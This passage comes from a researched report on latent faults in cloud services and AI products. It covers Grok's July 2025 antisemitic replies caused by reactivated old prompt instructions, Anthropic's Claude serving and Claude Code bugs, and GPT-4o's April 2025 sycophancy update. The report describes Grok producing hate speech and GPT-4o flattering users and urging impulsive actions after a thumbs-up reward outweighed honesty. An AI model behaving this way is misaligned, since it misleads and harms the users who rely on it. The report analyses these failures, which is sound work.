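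The two Microsoft studies use different categories, so they do not show that configuration became less of a problem between 2024 and 2025. The 24.5% that Chen and colleagues report includes plain misconfiguration (13.1%), updates to settings that conflicted with other components (6.4%), and missing or inflexible settings (5.0%). The last group includes fixed limits that the service outgrew, much like Cloudflare's limit of 200 features. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute 60% of their incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. About 40% of these were timeouts, in which an answer took too long. A timeout can be a symptom of another problem, so an incident that began with a changed setting could be counted here if its summary mentioned the timeout first.

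In both studies, the people who assigned the labels agreed closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, Chen and colleagues reached 0.93 for causes and Ranganathan and colleagues 0.89. The first figure is probably too high, because Chen and colleagues did several rounds of labeling and kept the one with the best agreement. The second is based on only 31 incidents.

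Chen and colleagues also found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. One reason is that many of the AI services were still under development and used monitors from older kinds of software. Another is that a model can return a bad answer without an error message. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service appeared to work, but its output was poor or its content filter allowed or blocked the wrong text.

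### What the counts cannot show

None of the four studies in the table has a category for latent behavior. Xu and colleagues count latent errors, but only in settings, and only among the configuration problems of one company's customers. The study of Linux kernel bugs by Bursey and colleagues comes closest to measuring latent behavior directly, but it uses bugs found by an automatic tester rather than through outages.

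A researcher trying to add the missing category would often lack the information. On the day of the Google outage, matthewnichols (2025), a Google community manager, blamed "an incorrect change to our API endpoints", the addresses at which other programs reach Google's services. Anyone with only that statement would record a bad change and miss the two-week-old code. Google later published a full account, but many companies do not. Gunawi and colleagues found no stated cause for 355 of their 597 outages.

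The newest collections also give causes only for incidents that companies chose to explain, so any share computed from them describes only those incidents. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine cloud systems as sources of incident reports. They rejected three because most of the reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs, and rejected Amazon's cloud because it had only 17 reports, though these were thorough. They then discarded every remaining report that lacked a cause or a repair. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but extracted causes only from Microsoft's 127. The bias could go either way, because a company may prefer to write about an intricate chain of events, or may leave out details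 that would embarrass it.

Microsoft's internal records avoid this selection, but they cover only severe incidents at one company, and outsiders cannot check them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that no public body investigates cloud outages by a common standard, while the United States has two agencies that do this for cars.

Another kind of evidence is where engineers make repairs. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined changes that followed incidents at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and found that a disproportionate number were in parts of the code that consist largely of configuration. This fits the idea that settings are a weak point, but engineers may repair a problem through the settings because that is quicker than changing the code. In the data from Chen and colleagues, code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, while changes to code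 resolved only 7.6%.

The counts are also weak evidence of how risky a single change is. Sun and colleagues write that large cloud services make hundreds of configuration changes a day. At 300 a day, a company makes about 110,000 a year, and if 30 of those lead to outages, that is only about one change in 3,700. With so many changes, almost every outage will also have come within a few hours after some change, whether or not that change contributed to it.

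## Grok, July 2025: deprecated instructions reach a live chatbot

On July 8, 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in some of its answers. It kept responding to users, whereas most users noticed the outages at Google and Cloudflare because pages stopped loading. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users of X can type "@grok" in a post, and the bot replies in public. According to xAI, a software update had given the bot old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. If so, the dormant part was a few sentences of English rather than a function like Power Peg.

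### Sixteen hours

xAI dates the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The next day, the bot was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. It then made a remark about the surname "Steinberg" on an account that apparently had nothing to do with her. When users asked what the remark meant, the bot replied with stereotypes about Jews. Neo-Nazi accounts joined in and goaded it into worse.

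Staff at xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and turned the bot off at 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the bot had also insulted Turkey's president and that a Turkish court restricted access to its posts. On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published an apology and a technical explanation on July 12 (still the night of July 11 in California). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the text.

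### How the old instructions worked

xAI blamed a change to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model and prepares its input. The update made this software add a block of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had meant to stop using, to the bot's normal ones. xAI has not published the code, but the fault may have amounted to something like this:

```
prompt = current_prompt
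if use_old_path:
    prompt = prompt + old_instructions
reply = model(prompt + thread)
```

Here `thread` is the conversation on X that the bot has to answer. Once `use_old_path` becomes true, the replies can change even though the model and `current_prompt` have not, so an engineer who checked only those two would find nothing wrong.

The block contained eleven instructions, and most look harmless, such as one to answer in the language of the post. xAI looked for the ones responsible by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether its behavior changes. It named three lines as the cause.

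One of the deprecated instructions described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A system prompt often describes a character, and the model then writes what that character would write. Training normally leads a chatbot to decline when a user invites it to insult an ethnic group, but declining would be out of character for the bot this instruction describes.

Another instruction told the bot to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply. The reply that best matches the tone of a neo-Nazi's post is a neo-Nazi reply, though the instruction is sensible for a joke or a post in Portuguese. The effect can build up over a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the thread the next one has to match.

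The third line told the bot to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post. People on X rarely answer a provocation with a polite refusal, so this line also pushed the bot away from its usual manner. The ban on repetition may also have done some harm, because if a post already contained an insinuation, the bot had to add something to it. xAI concluded that the three lines together made the bot put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

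None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic replies did not surprise him, because developers first train large language models on unfiltered text from the internet. The model could therefore already write such posts. Its later training and normal prompt had usually prevented this, but the old instructions weakened that restraint.

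xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. On July 12, however, Musk complained in a post that Maginative reproduces that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both statements can be true, because an update that leaves the model's weights unchanged can still bring out behavior latent in them.

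### Why xAI's tests did not catch it

In its explanation, xAI says it tests a new model first by itself and then connected to the @grok bot's prompt and tools. The second round includes simulations of the kinds of people who use X. It is more thorough than many companies' tests of a bare model, and it might have caught the July problem if xAI had run it on July 7. But these tests begin when a new model is ready, and the July 7 update kept the existing model, which xAI had tested earlier with a different prompt.

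xAI does say that it tests changes to @grok before release, without saying whether it tested this one. The engineers responsible may not have regarded it as a change to the chatbot at all.

Comparing the text the model received with the text xAI had approved would have been a much easier check. Part of the input changes with every post, but the fixed instructions do not, so eleven extra lines would have stood out. Nobody would have needed to predict what those lines would do.

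xAI had also tightened its controls two months earlier. In May, the bot had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the system prompt. It promised stricter review of prompt changes and constant monitoring, and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The review was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without permission. In July, the extra instructions arrived through code, and the monitoring still left the bot running until the following afternoon.

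### What outsiders can check

The posts and the shutdown were publicly visible. xAI is the only source for the rest of the account, including the time of the update, the contents of the old code, the results of the ablations and the claim that the model had not changed.

One piece of outside evidence supports the claim that the instructions were old. The July block told the bot that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to "mainstream authority or media". *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* shows the same wording in the prompt xAI published in May. However, that wording is not one of the three lines xAI blames.

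The public prompt history also contains a rival explanation. On the weekend before the incident, xAI added a line telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and another telling it to assume subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the change to Monday, July 7, citing a programmer who studied it, while NPR dates it to Sunday.) Wyatt Walls, who tests language models as a hobby, pointed out that an edit two days before the incident had also removed lines about treating posts on X and search results with caution. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 8 but did not mention it in its explanation of the incident.

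The New York Times measured the effect of these edits by putting political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, mostly on government and the economy, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. xAI had removed the old block by then, so the block cannot have caused that shift.

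It is harder to say how much the weekend's edits contributed to the praise of Hitler. xAI removed both the block and the "politically incorrect" line around the time it turned the bot off, so the end of the episode does not show how much each contributed. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the line was back within days in the prompt for Grok 4, the next model. No outbreak on the scale of July 8 seems to have followed, which suggests that the line was not enough by itself, although Grok 4 is a different model and may have responded to it differently.

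The Daily Dot reported that users found strange replies dating back to July 5, more than two days before the update. xAI's account is incomplete if those replies were openly antisemitic. If they were merely partisan, the public prompt changes could explain the later ones among them.

In a TechCrunch report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted, the historian Angus Johnston also disputes the idea that users simply manipulated Grok into its offensive posts. Engadget notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. An instruction to match the tone of a thread explains these references poorly. The line about not being afraid to offend explains them better, but following it would be a different failure from the excessive compliance that Musk described.

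Other critics suspected a change to the model itself. Read argues in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that changing the prompt is generally not enough to transform a chatbot's whole personality. Read mentions a theory that xAI had retrained Grok on users' replies to a request from Musk for "divisive facts", but notes that retraining is expensive. Walls suspected that xAI had quietly connected Grok 4 to the bot before its official launch. The main clue was a reply about the financier Jeffrey Epstein that the bot wrote in the first person, as if it were Musk. Grok 4 soon became known for looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

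Read's general point is a fair objection to blaming the public "politically incorrect" line. It is a weaker objection to blaming the old block, which Read does not discuss and which contained a direct instruction for the bot to imitate the people around it. Walls's theory is harder to dismiss. xAI said none of its other services were affected, and users found that Grok behaved normally in private chats, but this would be evidence against a fault in the model only if the private chats and the public bot ran the same model, which outsiders could not verify.

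### Retired text or a new instruction

If xAI's account is correct, the instructions were retired and later reactivated, as Power Peg was. But the effect of an English instruction depends on the model that receives it and on the rest of the prompt. xAI has not said when it last used the block or with which version of Grok. With an earlier, more cautious model, the line about tone might have produced nothing worse than slang. There is no evidence that the bot praised Hitler when the block was in regular use, so the behavior may have been new even if the instructions were old.

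The objection that an instruction is new to a model whenever someone adds it is partly right, because the deprecated instructions openly called for offensive replies. In threads where a user had already praised Hitler, the instruction to reflect the tone came close to an instruction to praise him too. But the deprecated instructions did not call for remarks about Jewish surnames, which are best classed as behavior that training had suppressed. The shift to the right under the weekend's prompt changes is a different case, because xAI had written new instructions and the model followed them.

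Unused instructions are in some ways harder to manage than unused code. A programmer can search for the calls to a function like `old_rate`, but a sentence in a prompt can influence every reply, even on subjects it does not mention, and can change the effect of the sentences around it. The usual tools for finding dead code look for functions that nothing calls, so they miss an obsolete sentence in a template that is still in use. Obsolete instructions are easy to remove, however. Once xAI had deleted the block, it could have no further effect, although the model's ability to write antisemitic posts remained in its weights.

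### xAI's repairs and later incidents

xAI deleted the block and reorganized the code around the bot. It then tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. This is a good way to confirm a repair, but it covers only conversations that have already gone wrong. xAI also announced better monitoring and new checks before release, without details, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. Publication would probably not have prevented the July incident, since xAI's public files do not seem to have contained the old block while it was active.

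A separate problem appeared in mid-July. When asked about its surname or opinions, Grok 4 searched the web for an answer and found the MechaHitler meme or Musk's views. Willison (2025) describes the prompt changes xAI made in response.

No later report shows that the deleted instructions returned, so that repair may well have held, but the model's underlying weakness remained. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested six AI models in more than 25,000 chats (ADL, 2026). The tests ran from August to October 2025, and Grok came last with an overall score of 21, behind Llama at 31 and Claude at 80, according to Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*. The index measures how well models recognize and counter antisemitic, anti-Zionist and extremist content, not how readily they produce it. Still, the low score suggests that Grok had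 weaker safeguards against producing such content than its competitors did.

In November 2025, Grok questioned in French whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used to kill people. *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports the French government's response, and prosecutors added the posts to an existing criminal investigation of X. In August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk himself and blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection occurs when a model treats outside text, such as a user's post, as an instruction from its operator. That would be similar to the July 2025 problem, but a chatbot usually can't access the records that would show why it gave a particular answer, so its own diagnosis is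 weak evidence.

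## Claude, 2025 and 2026: changed serving software, unchanged weights

In August and early September 2025, some answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model, got worse although its weights stayed the same. A few users who wrote in English got replies with a Thai word in the middle. The faults were in the serving software that runs the model, unlike at xAI the month before, where an update had changed the text that Grok received. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the episode, describes three separate faults, including a compiler bug that a workaround had been hiding.

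### How the serving software picks a token

For each position in its answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. In an example from Huyen (2024), the higher-scoring of two tokens has a probability of 73% at temperature 2, 88% at 1 and 98% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

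Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which samples from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the tokens by probability, which is awkward because Claude's models run on dozens of chips and each chip holds only some of the probabilities. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k selection, which finds the k most probable tokens quickly but may miss some of the less probable ones among them. A typical method divides the vocabulary into groups and keeps only the most probable token from each, so if two of the top k share a group, the less probable one is lost. The most probable token overall should always be kept, because no other token in its group can beat it.

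Suppose the text so far is "The Danube flows into the", only five tokens are possible, and k is 4. The last two columns give each token's chance in the final draw.

| Next token | Probability | With the correct top 4 | With the best token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 81% | 0% |
| sea | 12% | 12% | 60% |
| Adriatic | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Caspian | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Baltic | 1% | 0% | 5% |

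If "Black" and "Caspian" share a group, the approximation returns "Baltic" instead of "Caspian", which hardly matters. If a bug drops "Black", the other four tokens have 20% of the probability between them, and the software scales this up to 100%. The answer names a wrong sea 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it says that the Danube flows into the sea, which is vague but true, so a user would notice nothing wrong. At temperature zero, the software would always pick "sea".

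### A workaround that hid a second bug

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding.

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a decimal example in which a computer that can keep only three digits adds 1230 and 23.4 and gets 1250 instead of 1253.4. Claude's models computed the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. The relevant part of a TPU is built for fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into instructions for the chip, may therefore run some steps in fp32 to save time. A flag called `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, permits this.

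More precision sounds harmless, but two steps that use different formats can disagree. For example, suppose the best token has a probability of 0.4012, for which the nearest bf16 value is about 0.4004. One step looks for the highest probability, works in fp32 and finds 0.4012. The next step keeps every token with at least that probability, but reads the bf16 values. The best token now counts as 0.4004, falls short of its own probability and drops out. (This is not quantization, because the stored weights did not change.)

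By August 11, 2025, the engineers had a short program that reproduced the December problem, and the compiler turned out to be doing what the flag allowed. On August 26 (the postmortem also gives August 25), they deployed a rewrite of the token selection code that dealt with the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

The workaround had also been masking a bug in approximate top-k. The operation returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and with certain model configurations. The most probable token could therefore go missing again, and the rewrite did not fix this second cause.

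In this case, the gate was the workaround, the deployment change was its removal, and the trigger was a request that landed in a batch of the wrong size. Knight Capital would have avoided its loss by deleting code it no longer needed, whereas Anthropic's engineers ran into trouble by deleting code they thought they no longer needed. They had investigated properly, and their diagnosis of the December problem was right as far as it went, but nobody knew that the workaround was also suppressing the latent behavior.

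It is less clear whether the top-k bug was dormant in the strict sense. If the workaround put the best token back after the faulty step, the bug had been occurring for months with its effect hidden. Alternatively, the workaround may have changed the compiled program enough to prevent the bug. This is plausible because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic also found that the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

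Roune, who led the software work for the third generation of TPUs, calls this type of fault an intermittent correctness bug and considers it the worst type because the system keeps running and is only sometimes wrong. Roune thinks approximate top-k was a new XLA operation that had not been tested enough, even though XLA is probably the best-tested compiler of its kind. Other compilers also contain latent bugs. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes spending more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.

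Anthropic undid the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4. A September 9 status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, listed the fault as resolved. Anthropic then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and undid the change for that model on September 12. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. During the investigation, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. They switched to it and moved more of the calculation to fp32, accepting a small loss of speed. Anthropic has not published the share of requests that the bug affected.

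### Three faults at once

Two other faults overlapped with the compiler bug, and neither had been lying dormant.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | A wrong setting on TPU servers made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters or obvious errors in code |
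| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The best token sometimes went missing |

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next one.

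Engineers often find a fault by asking what the bad cases have in common, which was hard here because three faults were active at once. In late August, a Sonnet 4 user might have encountered any of them or none, so two people complaining on the same day could be describing different problems. Fixing one fault did not end the complaints, so a correct fix could look like a failure. Engineers at OpenAI describe a similar difficulty when investigating crashes. They spent a few days on a single crash without progress because they still assumed that all the bugs had one cause.

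### Why the tests of 2025 missed the faults

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released them first to a small "canary" group of servers. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, if Claude writes a wrong word in a program, it may notice and correct the error a few lines later, and the benchmark then counts the answer as right.

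Benchmarks are also too noisy to show a rare fault. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 test questions correctly, and a bug spoils 1% of the answers that would have been right, the expected score drops from 400 to 396, but chance alone typically moves it by about nine points. Comparing approximate top-k with an exact sort would have been far more sensitive, since every mismatch at the top would be an error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of such small automatic tests and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. The criticism is fair, although such a test would have had to run on real TPUs and at many batch sizes to catch the bug.

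Engineers also expect some variation between chips, and Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on TinyLlama, a small language model. Changing the format moved a typical token's score by about 0.026, while the top token scored 0.70 higher than the next one on average, and the first token of the answer was the same in all 100 tests. Rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but this is likely to happen somewhere in a long answer, and the two versions can differ from that point on. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model that writes long answers on different numbers and types of chips and at different batch sizes, always picking the most probable token. Accuracy varied by about 9% and the length of answers by up to about 9,000 tokens.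 Differences of that size can easily mask a fault in the serving software.

*Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reported cases in which serving software produced bad output without an error message. About 31% of the causes were logic errors in the serving program, and 25% were bugs in the specialized routines that do the heavy arithmetic. Another 19% came from limited numerical precision alone. These figures cover only faults that people found and reported, so they may understate the intermittent ones.

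Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic's engineers have only limited access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback, so they often could not look at the bad answers. They also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to how requests were distributed.

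### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that it had become less capable. Anthropic again found three causes, this time in Claude Code itself, and described them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Neither the weights nor the API had changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. A message in Claude Code explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After many complaints, Anthropic restored the high default on April 7. The change did not reactivate a latent behavior, since the setting worked as Anthropic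 expected and the mistake was in misjudging what users wanted.

The second change, on March 26, contained a real bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. It also uses a cache, which saves the work of processing the same text again but expires when a session is idle. After an hour's break, the whole conversation needs processing again anyway, so engineers decided to delete old reasoning at that point to make resuming cheaper. The program was supposed to do this once. Instead, it went on deleting at every turn for the rest of the session, as if someone had written:

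```
if idle_time > one_hour:
    clear_old = True
if clear_old:
    history = keep_latest_reasoning(history)
```

Nothing in this code, which is an illustration and not Anthropic's own, sets `clear_old` back to false. After the break, Claude kept working but lost track of why it was doing things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The constant deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

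This fault was latent because a session behaved normally until its user took a long break. Unlike the top-k bug, it did not exist before the update that delivered it. With so many users, somebody probably triggered it within hours, but a tester who never left a session idle could have used the update for weeks without seeing the fault.

The third change came on April 16 with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one showed that the line lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It does not name the evaluation or give a margin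 of error, but a similar drop on two models is less likely to be chance than a drop on one.

The brevity line is harder to classify than the effort setting because it asked for shorter text, not worse code. Still, calling the worse code a latent behavior would stretch the term, and it is simpler to describe it as a side effect of an ordinary change. Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so the length limit probably removed something the model was using.

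### How the caching bug got through

The caching change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that checked only the first turn after a break would have missed the bug, because deleting old reasoning was correct at that point. The bug also involved several systems, including the code that manages the conversation and the service that runs the model. Anthropic later gave its automatic code reviewer the change and the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

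Even after users complained, staff had trouble reproducing the fault. An internal experiment with message queues interfered, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Like the December 2024 workaround, this change was made by people who did not know about the bug it hid. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

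Some evidence of the decline comes from outside Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning would both explain this, but the audit does not show how much each contributed. InfoQ also cites a user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which do not match the line Anthropic published, so they may come from a different instruction. Fortune (2026) criticized Anthropic's slow response to complaints, while the company maintained that it had fully documented the causes.

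### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters in the output, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. These measures are suited to server faults, but they might not have caught the 2026 problems, because a test that sends questions directly to the model bypasses Claude Code.

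In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It told its developers to restrict instructions written for one model to that model, which would have kept the brevity line out of Opus 4.6's prompt. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. This should help in general, but it probably would not have exposed the caching bug, because the display change hid the bug in the public version too.

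If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will also give it a longer trial period and release it more gradually. This safeguard depends on someone recognizing such a change in advance, and Anthropic had regarded the caching change as an efficiency improvement.

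## GPT-4o, April 2025: an update lets sycophancy grow

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users told it. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the model most users got by default. Claude's faults had come from the serving software, but this update changed the model's weights through further training. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the plan "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and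 former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the update had clearly gone wrong, and late that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

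### How a new reward reverses a ranking

To prepare such an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from reward signals, each of which measures a quality such as correctness, safety or popularity with users. The result depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

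The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means an answer went wrong, but people also click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, published three days later on May 2, OpenAI said that the changes in the update had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

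A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Let p be the primary signal's rating of an answer, u the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up, and w the weight of the new signal:

score = (1 − w) × p + w × u

| Answer | p | u | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
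| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.69 |

The primary signal always scores the frank answer higher, but once w passes 2/7 (about 0.29), the flattering answer scores higher overall and training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In the example, if w is set to 0.25 and some other change lowers the frank answer's p from 0.8 to 0.75, the frank answer loses by 0.66 to 0.675, though it would stay ahead with either change alone. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

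Reinforcement learning of this kind acts on answers that the model already writes at least occasionally. A tendency to flatter can therefore be present but rare, because flattering answers usually score lower than the alternatives and training keeps making them less likely. The gate holding this tendency back is the trained habit of frankness, which the primary reward signal maintained. Because reward signals act only during training, OpenAI could not fix the deployed model by restoring the primary signal's weight. It had to change the prompt, train again or return to older model weights.

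### What the tests and the testers found

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. The few that scored best on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests, in which small groups of users get different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI also got good results from its offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas the users a model flatters usually mean no harm.

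The A/B tests counted thumbs-up clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. They were a poor check on the new reward signal, which came from the same kind of immediate approval, because a model trained to please users would probably do well on them.

The best warning came from staff who talked to the model at length before release, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the team's concern never reached the formal review. OpenAI released HH because users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". It promised to let personality problems block a launch even when metrics are good,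 and to add tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### Counting what an update loses

Average scores can hide what an update loses, just as they can for quantization. A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all N test items that flip in this way:

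negative flip rate = (items right before and wrong after) / N

Suppose the old model passes 800 of 1,000 prompts and the new one passes 830, but the new model fails 60 prompts that the old one passed and passes 90 that the old one failed. The negative flip rate is 6%, although the pass rate rose by 3 percentage points. The two totals alone are consistent with any negative flip rate from 0% to 17%, so researchers need both models' results on every prompt to calculate it.

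Some researchers divide the 60 negative flips by the 800 items that the old model got right, which gives 7.5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) instead uses the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, meaning errors the old model did not make. Here that share is 60 of 170, or 35%.

### Updates measured in 2025 and 2026

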